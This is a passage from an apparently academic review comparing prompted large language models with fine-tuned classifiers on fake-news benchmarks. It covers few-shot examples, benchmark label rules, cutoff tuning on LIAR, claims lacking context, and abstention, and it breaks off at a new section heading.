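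Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, also tested prompts that contained examples. They collected 10,000 political news articles from 2023 and had GPT-4 Turbo label each one as real or fake from its title and text. Eight reviewers then checked the labels. The F1 scores were:

| | No examples | Five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.478 | 0.557 | 0.774 |
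| Mistral 7B | 0.550 | 0.661 | 0.802 |
| RoBERTa | – | – | 0.897 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 25 to 30 points over prompting with no examples. The gains were similar, at 23 and 27 points, on a second set of 10,000 articles labelled by their publisher's reputation.

The first set is unusual because a prompted model, GPT-4 Turbo, drafted its labels, which reviewers then corrected. A detector scores well there by matching those corrected judgements. GPT-4 Turbo had only the title and the text, so the smaller models weren't missing any evidence, but they scored around 0.5 with no examples. They lacked either GPT-4 Turbo's skill or its standard for what counts as fake, and a few thousand labelled articles supplied much of what was missing.

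The large language models in these three studies all date from 2023 or 2024, and most of the fine-tuned ones are small. The gain from training could well be smaller for the leading models of 2026, which already perform better on many tasks.

### What a model can learn from four examples

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a few-shot prompt with four labelled examples, while BERT learned from 3,884 labelled items from GossipCop. The four examples closed about two thirds of the gap between zero-shot GPT-3.5 and BERT on GossipCop, and about as much on Weibo21.

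GPT-3.5 already has some notion of fake news before it sees any examples. Four labelled examples are enough to show it what kind of text to expect, which labels to use and how to format its answer. They also give it a rough idea of how this benchmark separates real news from fake, for instance that ordinary gossip about a new album counts as real. The model needs little more when the benchmark's labels follow the ordinary notion of fake news.

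Four examples are too few to reveal a statistical pattern. Suppose a phrase occurs in 5% of a benchmark's items, and most of the items that contain it are fake. The chance that at least one of four examples contains the phrase is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In 3,884 training items, the phrase would appear about 194 times, which is enough to estimate the share of fakes among those items to within about four percentage points. Even if the phrase does appear in one of the four examples, that example doesn't show whether the label is related to the phrase or to the item's topic, length or celebrity.

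Four examples with two possible labels each can be labelled in only 2⁴ = 16 ways, so they can divide the rules a model might consider into at most 16 groups. The choice among rules in the same group has to depend on what the model learned beforehand.

A balanced prompt also misrepresents how common fakes are. Half of the examples in Hu and colleagues' prompts were fake, compared with 19% of their GossipCop test items. BERT trained on thousands of items can learn the proportion of fakes if the training data have the same mix as the test data.

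### More examples, and better ones

Adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably help in Maggini and colleagues' tests. On hyperpartisan articles, Llama's F1 fell from 0.751 with one random example to 0.623 with four and 0.587 with ten. On FakeNewsNet, all three models did worse with ten random examples than with none. Some other combinations of model and dataset improved up to five or six examples and then levelled off or declined, and no number of examples was best overall.

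By contrast, Raza and colleagues found that five examples raised the F1 of their two models by 8 and 11 points. Ten examples per class did better than five, and the scores kept rising as they added more. With five examples, the models still scored 14 and 22 points below their fine-tuned versions.

The studies may disagree because their labels come from different sources. GPT-4 Turbo labelled Raza and colleagues' articles from their text alone, so each example contains whatever led to its label. A FakeNewsNet headline is a dozen words long, and whether it is true depends on events outside it. A model shown ten of these headlines with their labels may find nothing they have in common. Neither study tested this explanation, and the doubts about Maggini and colleagues' scoring also apply to their few-shot results.

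An LLM's performance depends on which examples are in the prompt, as well as how many. On the Bulgarian tweets, Llama's F1 with ten randomly chosen examples was 0.582, with a standard deviation of 0.100. The team ran the models at temperature zero, which removes random variation from the output, so nearly all of that spread must come from the choice of examples.

To make the choice less of a lottery, Maggini and colleagues also selected examples with a determinantal point process, a method that favours varied sets. A program turns each text into a vector and builds a grid K of the similarities between texts. It then picks a set Y with probability

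P(Y) = det(K_Y) / det(K + I),

where K_Y is the part of the grid for the texts in Y and I is the identity matrix. For two texts with similarity s, the determinant of K_Y is 1 − s². Two near-duplicates with s = 0.9 get a value of 0.19, while two unrelated texts with s = 0.2 get 0.96, so the program is about five times as likely to pick the unrelated pair. The varied sets sometimes reduced the spread between runs but didn't raise scores consistently. With ten varied examples on FakeNewsNet, Mistral-Nemo scored 0.519 instead of 0.500, but Llama fell from 0.243 to 0.202 and Qwen from 0.208 to 0.159.

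The order of the examples in a prompt also adds noise. Four examples can be arranged in 24 ways, and Maggini and colleagues cite earlier research in which the order noticeably changed the results, although they didn't vary it themselves. Order matters much less for a trained classifier, because it goes through its thousands of examples several times and none of them comes right before the text to be classified.

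Another approach is to choose examples that resemble the item being checked. *Collaborative Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for breaking news, where no labelled items exist yet. Its system searches the web and a collection of news articles, then ranks the results with BM25, which scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. It labels each retrieved article *at random* with a synonym of "real" or "fake".

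This rests on earlier findings that examples help mainly by showing a model the right kind of text and the right set of labels, even when individual labels are wrong. In later rounds, the system uses examples on which the language model and a trained RoBERTa agree and RoBERTa's confidence is high.

On Twitter16, a dataset of Twitter posts, Llama 3 8B was 56.2% accurate without examples and 62.2% accurate with ordinary few-shot prompting. RoBERTa, trained on earlier events, reached 64.4%, and the full system that combines the two models reached 77.2%. On a second dataset, Pheme, ordinary examples raised Llama's accuracy by only 1.4 points. The full system also fetches background from Wikipedia and retrains RoBERTa in each round, so we can't tell from its score how much the similar examples contributed. If randomly labelled examples help at all, then part of what a few-shot prompt provides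 is unrelated to the benchmark's rule for what is fake.

### What fine-tuning changes

These experiments suggest that large language models don't trail trained classifiers because they lack the capacity for the task. With a small correction to their weights learned from labelled items, the same models do about as well as a trained encoder or come much closer to it. Models with ten times as many weights did no better when prompted, and models that performed very differently when prompted performed almost equally well after training.

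The benefit depends on the benchmark. The tie on LIAR suggests that labelled examples help only when the training items contain something that carries over to the test items.

What the models learn from labelled examples is less clear. Some of the gain surely comes from fixing problems of form, such as Mistral 7B's refusals and Qwen's unreadable Spanish answers. Some may come from moving the cutoff between "real" and "fake" to suit the benchmark. But a model needs few examples to learn either, and Wang and colleagues, who trained detectors on between 1,000 and 60,000 articles, found substantial gains up to about 20,000. The models must have learned something more detailed from the later thousands.

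A fine-tuned model need not learn anything about truth from labelled examples. A model fine-tuned on MegaFake would score the same if the "fake" and "legitimate" labels were swapped, as they may have been. A prompted model starts from the ordinary meaning of the two words, so it loses points wherever the benchmark's labels depart from that meaning.

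## Each benchmark's own definition of fake

The argument that unstated definitions of "fake" explain part of the gap has four steps:

1. Benchmarks follow different label rules, meaning the definitions and procedures by which their makers decided what counts as fake.
2. A trained classifier can pick up a benchmark's rule from the labelled examples.
3. A prompted model gets only a word such as "fake" or "false" and has to guess the rule.
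4. Some of the prompted model's errors are therefore disagreements about the rule, not about the facts.

Benchmarks clearly differ in their rules for what counts as fake, but it is much harder to show how many points a prompted model loses by guessing those rules wrongly.

### How far the rules differ

Thibault and colleagues recorded how each dataset in their collection got its labels. Some labels came from human experts, some from crowd workers, and some from an algorithm, while others were based on the source of the item.

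Researchers can also apply different rules to the same dataset. Pelrine and colleagues counted LIAR's "half true" statements as true, which they call the most typical choice, and left some earlier studies out of their comparison because those had divided the ratings differently. Thibault and colleagues put partly true claims in a separate "mixed" category in their merged collection. The correct answer for the 21% of LIAR's test set rated "half true" therefore depends on the study.

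Trained classifiers do seem to learn something about where the line between true and false falls. Pelrine and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on LIAR twice, once with all six ratings and once with the ratings merged into two labels, and scored both versions on the two-way task. The version trained on six ratings was slightly more accurate on LIAR (64.7% against 63.5%) and clearly more accurate on LIAR-New (75.8% against 69.4%), the team's own set of 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between late 2021 and late 2022. Unlike the merged labels, the six ratings distinguish statements that are close to the line from those that are far from it.

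The classifiers didn't learn LIAR's exact ratings well, though. The best encoder named the right rating 29.9% of the time and GPT-4 28.1%, while always answering "half true" would be right 20.9% of the time. A classifier given only the statement has no information about what the speaker left out, which may be why thousands of labelled examples helped so little.

Some labels are impossible to guess, such as "other" in CT-FAN-22. Pelrine and colleagues consider this category poorly defined, since it may mean only that nobody had verified the article. They counted every "other" article as an error for their models, so the F1 for that class was zero and the macro F1 could not exceed 0.75. When they dropped the category, GPT-4's macro F1 on the English articles rose from 0.428 to 0.586, and that of a RoBERTa trained on LIAR rose from 0.268 to 0.365. Most of each increase comes from averaging over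 three classes instead of four, which multiplies the score by 4/3. GPT-4 gained more points than RoBERTa only because its score was higher to begin with.

### Where to cut the scale on LIAR

To label a statement real or fake, a model must judge both how accurate the statement is and how inaccurate it must be to count as false. Pelrine and colleagues could separate these judgements because their prompt asked for a score from 0 to 100 and they chose the cutoff themselves.

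Suppose someone claims, "The mayor's budget takes $2 million from our schools," when the budget ends a $2 million building grant but raises total school spending by $5 million. A model that has these facts might score the claim 60 for truth, because the cut is real. PolitiFact's fact-checkers might accept all the same facts and rate the claim "mostly false", because it has some truth in it but omits a fact that would change the impression it gives. The model's score then counts as an error if the cutoff for "true" is 50, but as correct if the cutoff is 71.

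A cutoff of 71 worked best on LIAR's 1,284 validation statements. Using it instead of 50 raised GPT-4's F1 on the test set from 60.9 to 68.1 and its accuracy from 64.9% to 68.2%.

The team noted that GPT-4 leaned towards "true". With the cutoff at 50, its accuracy of 64.9% and F1 of 60.9 imply that it labelled roughly 75% to 82% of the test statements true, depending on how the team averaged the F1. By PolitiFact's ratings, 56% of the statements were true.

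Raising the cutoff also creates errors. A "half true" statement that GPT-4 scored 65 is correct with the cutoff at 50 and wrong with the cutoff at 71. The change in the number of correct answers is

F − T,

where F and T are the numbers of false and true statements with scores between the two cutoffs. On LIAR's 1,267 test statements the difference came to about 42.

Choosing the higher cutoff uses very little information from the labels. GPT-4's weights stay the same, the prompt contains no examples, and the validation labels serve only to pick one of 101 whole numbers, which takes at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Yet the change moved GPT-4 from nearly five F1 points behind ConvBERT, the best encoder, to about two points ahead.

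Pelrine and colleagues also tried a slightly richer correction called Platt's method, which turns a score x into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

and fits the two numbers a and b to the validation labels. GPT-4's raw scores were poor estimates of how likely a statement was to be true. After the correction, its probabilities differed from the actual share of true statements by 5.9 points on average.

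This is the best evidence for the label-rule argument, but it has three weaknesses. One is that the prompt asking for 0 or 1 reached an F1 of 66.5 without any validation labels. That beat the researchers' method of splitting the scale in the middle, and it fell only 1.6 points short of the tuned cutoff, a gap close to the sampling error. Much of the seven-point gain from tuning therefore came from correcting the researchers' poor choice of cutoff, and doesn't show that GPT-4 misinterpreted what PolitiFact means by false.

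The team also tuned the cutoff for one other model, Google's PaLM 2 Bison from 2023, but its performance didn't improve significantly.

Finally, the best cutoff depends on the mix of items as well as on the rule. If a share q of the statements is false, a system that aims for accuracy should answer "false" at a score s whenever

q · P(s | false) > (1 − q) · P(s | true).

In LIAR's test set, the share of false statements, q, is 0.44, so the answer should be "false" only for scores at least 1.3 times as common among false statements as among true ones. In LIAR-New, q is 0.85, so the answer should be "false" even for a score five times as common among true statements. Both sets come from PolitiFact and use the same ratings, but a cutoff tuned on one would be wrong for the other. A trained classifier has this problem only when the share of false statements differs between the training and test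 data.

### Borderline ratings and second opinions

One member of the Pelrine team read GPT-4's explanations for 20 answers that were marked wrong because they disagreed with PolitiFact's ratings, and found 13 of the explanations reasonable. In many of those 13 cases, GPT-4 had given a score between 40 and 60. It agreed with PolitiFact that the statement was mixed, but the two were on opposite sides of the cutoff, as in the budget example. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one team member reading 20 explanations.

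Such near misses could be common, because 477 of LIAR's 1,267 test statements (38%) are rated "barely true" or "half true", the two ratings on either side of the line between fake and real. Moving one of these statements a single step across that line on the six-step scale reverses its two-way label.

Professional fact-checkers could easily rate the same claim one step apart on PolitiFact's scale. LIAR's maker reported a kappa of 0.82, but that came from rereading PolitiFact's own reports, so it doesn't show how often a second organisation would reach the same rating from the claim alone. If a second organisation put one in five of the 477 test statements rated half-true or barely-true on the other side of the line between real and fake, about 95 labels would change, or 7.5% of the test set. A detector that agreed perfectly with that organisation would then score 92.5% on LIAR.

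This kind of disagreement could favour trained classifiers only if one organisation had consistent habits that a classifier could learn from thousands of its ratings, such as rating tax claims harshly when they omit context. GPT-4 and the encoders tied on LIAR, which suggests either that PolitiFact has few such habits or that they are hard to detect from the statements alone.

### Giving the model a definition

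The most direct test of the argument would be to tell the prompted model the rule. Maggini and colleagues came close. A political scientist helped them write two richer versions of the plain zero-shot prompt. One adds a definition of fake news as purposely made, sensational, emotionally charged, misleading or invented, and imitating mainstream news. The other, the codebook, adds a list of contrasts. In it, real news comes from established media or government sources, gives specific references and numbers, and uses neutral language, while fake news has anonymous sources, makes sweeping claims, and reads like clickbait.

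On FakeNewsNet headlines the weighted F1 scores were:

| | Plain prompt | With definition | With codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.364 | 0.412 | 0.388 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.328 | 0.257 | 0.341 |

The largest gain is five points, while fine-tuning raised all these models to at least 0.855. The benefit is no clearer on the Spanish and Portuguese datasets. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the definition raised the score in five and lowered it in four. The codebook raised it in five, lowered it in three and did not change it in one.

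The biggest change was on the Spanish articles, where Qwen's F1 fell from 0.469 to 0.194 with the expert's definition. Maggini and colleagues suggest that this definition clashed with the one Qwen had learned in training. If so, a definition can matter a great deal. But the doubts about the team's Spanish scores apply here too, and a change in answer format or reversed labels could account for the whole drop.

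Adding a definition helped more on some of the team's other tasks. On hyperpartisan articles, it raised Llama's F1 from 0.678 to 0.738 and Mistral-Nemo's from 0.686 to 0.740. On Bulgarian tweets about COVID-19, a definition of "harmful" raised Llama's F1 from 0.507 to 0.676, though Qwen got worse at spotting harmful tweets in all three languages. Whether an article is one-sided or a tweet is harmful depends largely on the words, so a better description of the category can help a model recognize it. A description of fake news is less useful because a true headline, such as one about a celebrity divorce, can match every item in it.

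However, the results are poor evidence against the label-rule argument, because neither prompt contained the benchmark's rule. FakeNewsNet's labels don't measure intent or sensational language. In its gossip part, they depend on GossipCop's score or, for E! Online stories, on the publisher alone. True celebrity news is often sensational and often cites unnamed insiders, so the expert's definition may have made the models disagree with the labels more often.

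A prompt could state GossipCop's actual labeling rule, but the model would gain little from it, because the headline doesn't show GossipCop's score and usually doesn't show the publisher. Knowing that E! Online stories count as real helps only if something in the text identifies E! Online as the source. It is more useful to tell the model where PolitiFact separates real from fake, because the model can apply that rule to statements whose facts it knows.

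### Real gossip that models call fake

Trained classifiers lead by the widest margin on GossipCop, so it matters whether prompted models apply a stricter standard to gossip than the benchmark does. Lai (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* with four models that were current at the start of 2026. From the GossipCop items labelled real, Lai selected 1,421 articles about celebrities and private life and 379 on subjects such as politics and crime, using DeepSeek-V3.2 to sort them by subject. Two people checked a sample of 400 articles. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86, and their labels matched the model's on 93%. Each of the four models then judged the articles real or fake, without examples or evidence.

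The benchmark labels every article in this test as real, so every "fake" answer counts as a false alarm. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment articles fake but only 7.4% of the others. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment articles and 12.1% of the others fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave few false alarms and showed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

To test whether writing style was responsible, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 entertainment articles as hard news, keeping the claims the same. DeepSeek still labeled 10% of the articles fake, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. Neither rate fell, so style alone is an unlikely cause.

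Lai sorted 85 false alarms, real stories that the models called fake, by the one-sentence reason given with each answer. In 34% the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify, in 25% it treated entertainment journalism as less trustworthy in general, and in 7% it did both. The rest fitted neither pattern. A model's explanations of its own answers can be unreliable, but these suggest that the models took a lack of confirmation as a reason to answer "fake", whereas GossipCop can label an unconfirmed story "real" because of who published it.

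If the problem is the standard, an instruction might correct it. Lai told the models to act as fact-checkers specialising in entertainment news and reran DeepSeek on its 249 false alarms from the entertainment group. Rerunning the original prompt changed 94 of them to "real", although the temperature was zero. The new role corrected 77 of the remaining 155, about half. It didn't make DeepSeek miss more fakes. DeepSeek caught 53.9% of 347 fake entertainment articles with the new role and 51.3% without it, a difference that could be chance. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, the same role corrected three of 33 false alarms but turned seven correct answers into false alarms.

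By these figures, this kind of doubt can explain little of the GossipCop gap. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake entertainment articles, DeepSeek's rates give an accuracy of (82.5 + 51.3) / 2, or about 67%. False alarms lower its accuracy by about 9 points, and missed fakes, its larger problem with gossip, lower it by 24. If it still missed almost half of the fakes, it would have to label every real article correctly to reach about 76%, roughly the level of BERT on the balanced GossipCop test in *MANTIS*.

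Low false-alarm rates don't prove that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash have good judgement, because a model that answered "real" every time would raise no false alarms. Lai's test on fake articles covered only DeepSeek.

### Valid reasons behind "wrong" answers

Thibault and colleagues argue more broadly that labels such as "true" and "false" are a poor way to judge any system that explains its answers. Their evidence comes from a GPT-4 system that searched the web before giving a verdict. The system rejected the claim "Vietnam is a place," from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, because Vietnam is more than a place, it is a country. In LIAR-New, PolitiFact had rated one statement false because it accompanied a fake video. The statement doesn't mention the video and is true by itself, so the system's answer was reasonable but counted as an error.

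Two expert annotators read the reasons behind answers that didn't match the label to see how common such cases are. On LIAR-New, 55 of 100 answers had valid reasons and 30 had invalid ones. On FEVER, 38 of 100 had valid reasons and 34 had invalid ones. On MM-COVID, a pandemic dataset, 39 of 70 had valid reasons and 3 had invalid ones. Answers that matched the label rarely had invalid reasons (one in 100 on LIAR-New and none in 100 on MM-COVID).

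The effect on a score could be large. If a system has a measured accuracy of a, a share v of its "wrong" answers has valid reasons, and a share w of its "right" answers has invalid ones, the share of answers with valid reasons is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)v.

With the LIAR-New figures, a measured accuracy of 70% becomes about 86%. Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a reasonable lower bound for such systems but a terrible upper bound, and that earlier comparisons with trained classifiers may have underrated language models.

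However, a valid reason is a weaker standard than a correct verdict. The two annotators agreed on only 60% of the LIAR-New cases before discussing them, so the 55 could have been quite different with other annotators. The team also tried automating the judgement by having GPT-4 score, from 0 to 10, how far an explanation contradicts the fact-checking article. Even with the cutoff that best fitted the annotators' decisions, this method agreed with them only 68% of the time, and the team advises against using it as the main measure.

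The conclusion about trained classifiers also depends on how many of their errors are defensible, which has not been measured. Some of them are. If RoBERTa had labelled the statement from the fake video "true", that label would have been as defensible as GPT-4's. Correcting for defensible errors narrows the gap only if prompted models make more of them than the classifier does. Annotators could check this by judging whether each wrong label fits the text, without knowing which system produced it. Thibault and colleagues instead had annotators read one system's reasons, which are likely to make its answers look better than bare labels would.

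## Claims that cannot be judged from their text alone

In the school budget example, a model and a fact-checker could agree on every fact and still disagree about the label. Other claims omit information a reader needs before looking up any facts. Pelrine and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat". Nobody can check this without knowing which senator is meant. A clearer label rule wouldn't help, and a stronger model could only make a better guess about who it was.

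Missing context explains the gap only if it costs prompted models more than trained classifiers.

### Possible, Hard and Impossible claims

Three annotators sorted all 1,957 statements in LIAR-New by whether the text gives enough context to judge the claim. They marked a statement "Possible" if the claim is clear by itself or the missing context hardly matters. "Hard" statements lack important context that a reader might still work out, as in "Senator X is against the $15 million cut". "Impossible" statements lack context that nobody can recover, or make no claim at all. LIAR-New has 927 Possible, 581 Hard and 449 Impossible statements.

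These labels are noisy. In a first attempt with only two categories, two annotators disagreed on 72 of the 200 statements they both labelled. With three categories, all three annotators agreed on only 363 of the 1,957 statements. On 342, at least one annotator chose Possible and another chose Impossible. They settled these 342 conflicts by review and discussion, and the milder disagreements by majority vote.

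*Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (Orlovskiy, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) examined what information was missing from the 1,030 Hard and Impossible statements. In 97.2% of them, the most important missing information was a person, a place, a date, the text or subject under discussion, or a picture or recording. For example, "Image shows Donald Trump's new Christmas card" cannot be judged without the image.

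### GPT-4 leads on clear claims and trails on unclear ones

Pelrine and colleagues then tested GPT-4 (the March 2023 version, answering 0 or 1) and RoBERTa-large on each group. They had trained RoBERTa on LIAR's six ratings, without any data from LIAR-New.

| | GPT-4 accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | GPT-4 macro F1 | RoBERTa macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91.0% | 79.4% | 0.737 | 0.573 |
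| Hard | 74.0% | 63.9% | 0.688 | 0.609 |
| Impossible | 71.0% | 83.6% | 0.585 | 0.715 |
| All | 81.2% | 75.8% | 0.688 | 0.640 |

GPT-4 leads RoBERTa by 11.6 points on Possible statements and trails it by 12.6 on Impossible ones. The same reversal appears when GPT-4 gets the 0-to-100 prompt and when RoBERTa is trained on two labels, so it doesn't depend on a single prompt or training run.

RoBERTa did best on statements that cannot be judged from their text alone. Suppose the claim "the senator said the earth is flat" is true of one senator and false of another. A detector that reads only the text must give the same answer both times, so it will get one wrong. It can beat guessing only if the wording of claims in the dataset predicts whether they are true. Such a pattern reflects what PolitiFact chooses to check and how people phrase those claims, and it may not hold elsewhere.

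GPT-4 also beat random guessing on the Impossible statements, though by a smaller margin. Pelrine and colleagues read its explanations for 100 statements marked impossible in the first round of labelling. When GPT-4 was right, it had often relied on general knowledge or assumed that the statement was about the United States, which is likely for a PolitiFact statement. Some of the statements were also easier than their label suggests. For example, "There are 63 million abortions a year in this country" would be false of any country.

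### Could the class balance produce the reversal?

Always answering "false" on LIAR-New gives 85.0% accuracy, because 1,663 of its 1,957 statements are false. That is higher than the overall accuracy of either GPT-4 or RoBERTa. If the three groups differ in their share of false statements, accuracy could differ between them for reasons unrelated to missing context.

Pelrine and colleagues don't give the balance for each group, but the published scores limit what it can be. Let *a* be the share of all items that are true and labelled correctly, *b* the share that are false and labelled correctly, and *e* the share labelled wrongly. Then a + b is the accuracy, and

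macro F1 = ½ [2a / (2a + e) + 2b / (2b + e)].

GPT-4's accuracy of 0.910 and macro F1 of 0.737 on the Possible statements imply that it correctly labelled about 5% of them as true and 86% as false. At least 5% of the statements are therefore true, and at most 14% are, even if every error was on a true one. The combined limits from all four systems put the false share at about 86–95% for Possible statements and 74–89% for Impossible ones.

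If the balance were the whole explanation, each system would be equally good at recognising true statements in both groups, and equally good at recognising false ones. With q as the share of true statements, GPT-4's lead would be

q · d_true + (1 − q) · d_false,

where d_true and d_false are its leads on true and false statements. The lead swings by 24.2 points between the groups, while q can change by about 20 points at most. Even at that extreme, GPT-4 would have to get practically every true statement wrong and RoBERTa every one right. But GPT-4 labelled roughly 45 true statements correctly in the Possible group alone. The class balance can't produce the reversal.

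By the same calculation, RoBERTa's advantage on Impossible statements comes mostly from the false ones. It recognised about 50 more of these than GPT-4, which labelled them as true. The two models recognised about the same number of true statements, roughly 41 for RoBERTa and 36 for GPT-4.

One of GPT-4's errors suggests why prompted models do worse than trained classifiers on claims that can't be judged from their text alone. The statement claimed that pictures proved climate change had wiped out Greenland's ice sheet and hurt a polar bear within ten years. GPT-4 couldn't see the pictures, assumed they existed, and gave the statement 70 out of 100. PolitiFact rated it false because the picture of Greenland had nothing to do with the polar bear. A trained classifier can get such a statement right without the pictures if it has learned that statements worded like this one are usually false.

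The class balance changes how to read the accuracy figures. On Possible statements, RoBERTa's 79.4% is worse than always answering "false", and GPT-4's 91.0% may be no better. Macro F1 is the safer guide here, and it shows the same reversal.

### How common such claims are

Thibault and colleagues asked how far the problem extends beyond PolitiFact. Eight annotators judged 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, about 42 from each, and a language model (GPT-4o-mini) judged another 300 from each. They used three categories:

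- *Feasible* claims give enough context for an AI system to judge them, such as "Bill Clinton death ruled a homicide, death by poison."
- *Feasible with web search* claims lack something that a search could supply. One example is the claim that a Spanish law let people go running during the country's state of alarm.
- *Not feasible* claims are too vague even for a search. One example blames a rise in COVID-19 cases on increased testing but names no time or place.

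All eight annotators and the model judged that at least half of the claims can't be properly assessed without search. Even with search, 24 of the 29 datasets, including LIAR and LIAR-New, fell short of the team's standard that three quarters of the claims be feasible to assess. Four of the five that passed (FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer and FaVIQ) consist mostly of claims made from Wikipedia text or existing questions, while the datasets that failed mostly contain claims from fact-checkers, news sites and social media.

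The annotators agreed on 76.9% of the claims they labeled in common, with a kappa of 0.519. The team points out that a majority vote is a poor way to settle disagreements, because a single annotator who thinks of a second reading shows that the claim is ambiguous. The team therefore averaged a strict count, which treated ties as "not feasible", and a generous one.

A model may already know the facts needed to judge claims in the middle category, such as the Spanish law. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can verify many claims from memory alone. On such claims, a large language model should have an advantage over a small classifier, as GPT-4 did on the Hard statements in LIAR-New. Only the last category resembles the Impossible statements, on which the classifier outperformed GPT-4.

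### What this does to rankings

Suppose a share u of a benchmark's claims can't be judged. The measured lead of one system over another is then

(1 − u) · L_judgeable + u · L_unjudgeable,

where the two L's are its leads on each kind of claim. If both systems guess equally well on the unjudgeable claims, L_unjudgeable is zero and the measured lead shrinks. With u at one half, a real ten-point lead appears as five, and detecting it takes about four times as many test items.

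If one system has learned patterns that another lacks, the share of claims that cannot be judged from their text can change which system ranks higher. In LIAR-New, GPT-4 leads by about 11 points on the Possible and Hard statements together but trails by 12.6 on the Impossible ones, which make up 23% of the set. Its overall lead would vanish if the Impossible share reached about 47%. Thibault and colleagues warn that comparisons on such data may identify the system that best learns accidental patterns rather than the one that best judges truth.

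GPT-4o, with web search, judged 300 claims from each dataset. Feasibility barely predicted which individual claims it would judge correctly, with an average macro F1 of 0.514, when chance is about 0.5. A model can guess correctly on an infeasible claim and be wrong about a feasible one. The link between feasibility and correct answers was much stronger across whole datasets (a correlation of 0.56), though datasets with vague claims may also be harder in other ways.

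Longer texts supply more context. Six of nine datasets of paragraphs or articles met the standard when judged by the language model alone. One of the six was CT-FAN, the source of the news articles on which GPT models beat RoBERTa by a factor of two. The study didn't assess GossipCop, where trained classifiers have their widest lead, so it didn't test whether missing context explains that lead. Lai found that models often called real gossip fake because they couldn't verify it, which is a hint that missing context matters.

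### Letting the model answer "uncertain"

Most benchmark studies require the model to choose between two labels. When Pelrine and colleagues let GPT-4 answer 0.5 for "uncertain", it did so for 906 statements: 306 of the 449 rated Impossible (68%), 352 of the 581 rated Hard (61%) and 248 of the 927 rated Possible (27%). Its accuracy on the remaining 1,051 was 92.3%, up from 81.2% when it had to label every statement.

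A system that may decline to answer has two scores, its coverage (the share of items it answers) and its error rate on those items. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) calls this selective prediction. GPT-4's coverage was 54% and its error rate was 7.7%.

Most of the statements GPT-4 answered were false, so the 92.3% is weak evidence of improvement. By the calculation above, always answering "false" would have scored between 87% and 95% on those statements. The rise in macro F1 from 0.688 to 0.768 is better evidence of a real gain.

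Coverage also depends heavily on the prompt. With Pelrine and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4 answered about 36% of the Hard and Impossible statements. When Orlovskiy and colleagues used a similar prompt, it answered only 16.7% of them, with an accuracy of 91.3%.

Prompted models rarely abstain unless told that they may. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered all 100 questions in a test where the right response was always to abstain. When told to abstain if evidence was missing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5 on 62. Since the test had no questions that the models should have answered, it can't show whether they can tell which questions to answer. GPT-4's responses on LIAR-New are better evidence of that ability, because it abstained far more often on Impossible statements than on Possible ones.

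### Do forced answers hurt prompted models more?

Claims that cannot be judged from their text have only a small direct effect on accuracy on LIAR. GPT-4 refused to score 69 of the 1,267 test statements, including fragments such as "On redistricting" and "On banning earmarks". One of the researchers checked them and found that none could be judged from its text. The random labels that replaced the refusals are right about half the time, while RoBERTa labelled 41 of the 69 correctly. The difference is about half a percentage point of accuracy over the whole test, and RoBERTa's result on the 69 could be luck.

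The scoring convention costs much more when a model uses the option to abstain freely. If random labels replaced GPT-4's 906 "uncertain" answers on LIAR-New, its accuracy would be

(0.923 × 1,051 + 0.5 × 906) / 1,957 ≈ 73%.

That is below RoBERTa's 75.8% and well below the 81.2% that GPT-4 reached when it had to guess. If abstentions counted as errors, GPT-4 would score about 50%. Either way of scoring "uncertain" would put the trained classifier first, although GPT-4 was more accurate on the statements it chose to answer.

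A forced choice partly protects GPT-4's score, because its guesses are better than chance. But RoBERTa guesses better than GPT-4 on claims that nobody can judge, so a forced choice still favours the trained classifier there. The Impossible statements reduce GPT-4's overall lead on LIAR-New by about three points. They could have a larger effect on LIAR, where GPT-4 chose "uncertain" for 914 of the 1,267 test statements and reached 82.2% on the rest, but nobody has sorted the whole LIAR test set into Possible and Impossible statements.

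Researchers could measure how much missing context contributes to the gap by supplying it to both kinds of system. Orlovskiy and colleagues supplied it only to GPT-4. The model asked one clarifying question about each Hard or Impossible statement, and a second copy of GPT-4 answered as a user would, using PolitiFact's article. When GPT-4 had to give a verdict on every statement, macro F1 rose from 0.565 to 0.689. Part of that gain may have come from answers that revealed more than a real user would know. RoBERTa never received the same answers, so we don't know how much it would have gained.

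Trained classifiers could abstain too. Pelrine and colleagues dropped the statements that GPT-4 scored between 49 and 51 with the 0-to-100 prompt, and those to which RoBERTa gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. GPT-4's macro F1 rose from 0.605 to 0.643, and RoBERTa's only from 0.603 to 0.607. But a classifier whose probabilities seldom fall in that narrow range would lose few statements. RoBERTa's probabilities do carry some information about which statements it can't judge. They were on average 0.232 away from 0.5 on the 69 LIAR statements that GPT-4 refused, compared with 0.338 on the others. A fairer test would compare the systems' errors when each answers only the 54% of statements it is most confident about.

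## Word, topic, date and style cues in the training data

RoBERTa beat GPT-4 on statements that nobody can judge from their text, so it must have learned something from LIAR besides how to tell true claims from false ones. A pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has no dependable link to truth is called a shortcut. If trained classifiers lead because of shortcuts, their lead should shrink or vanish when the cues change.

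### How shortcuts get into a dataset

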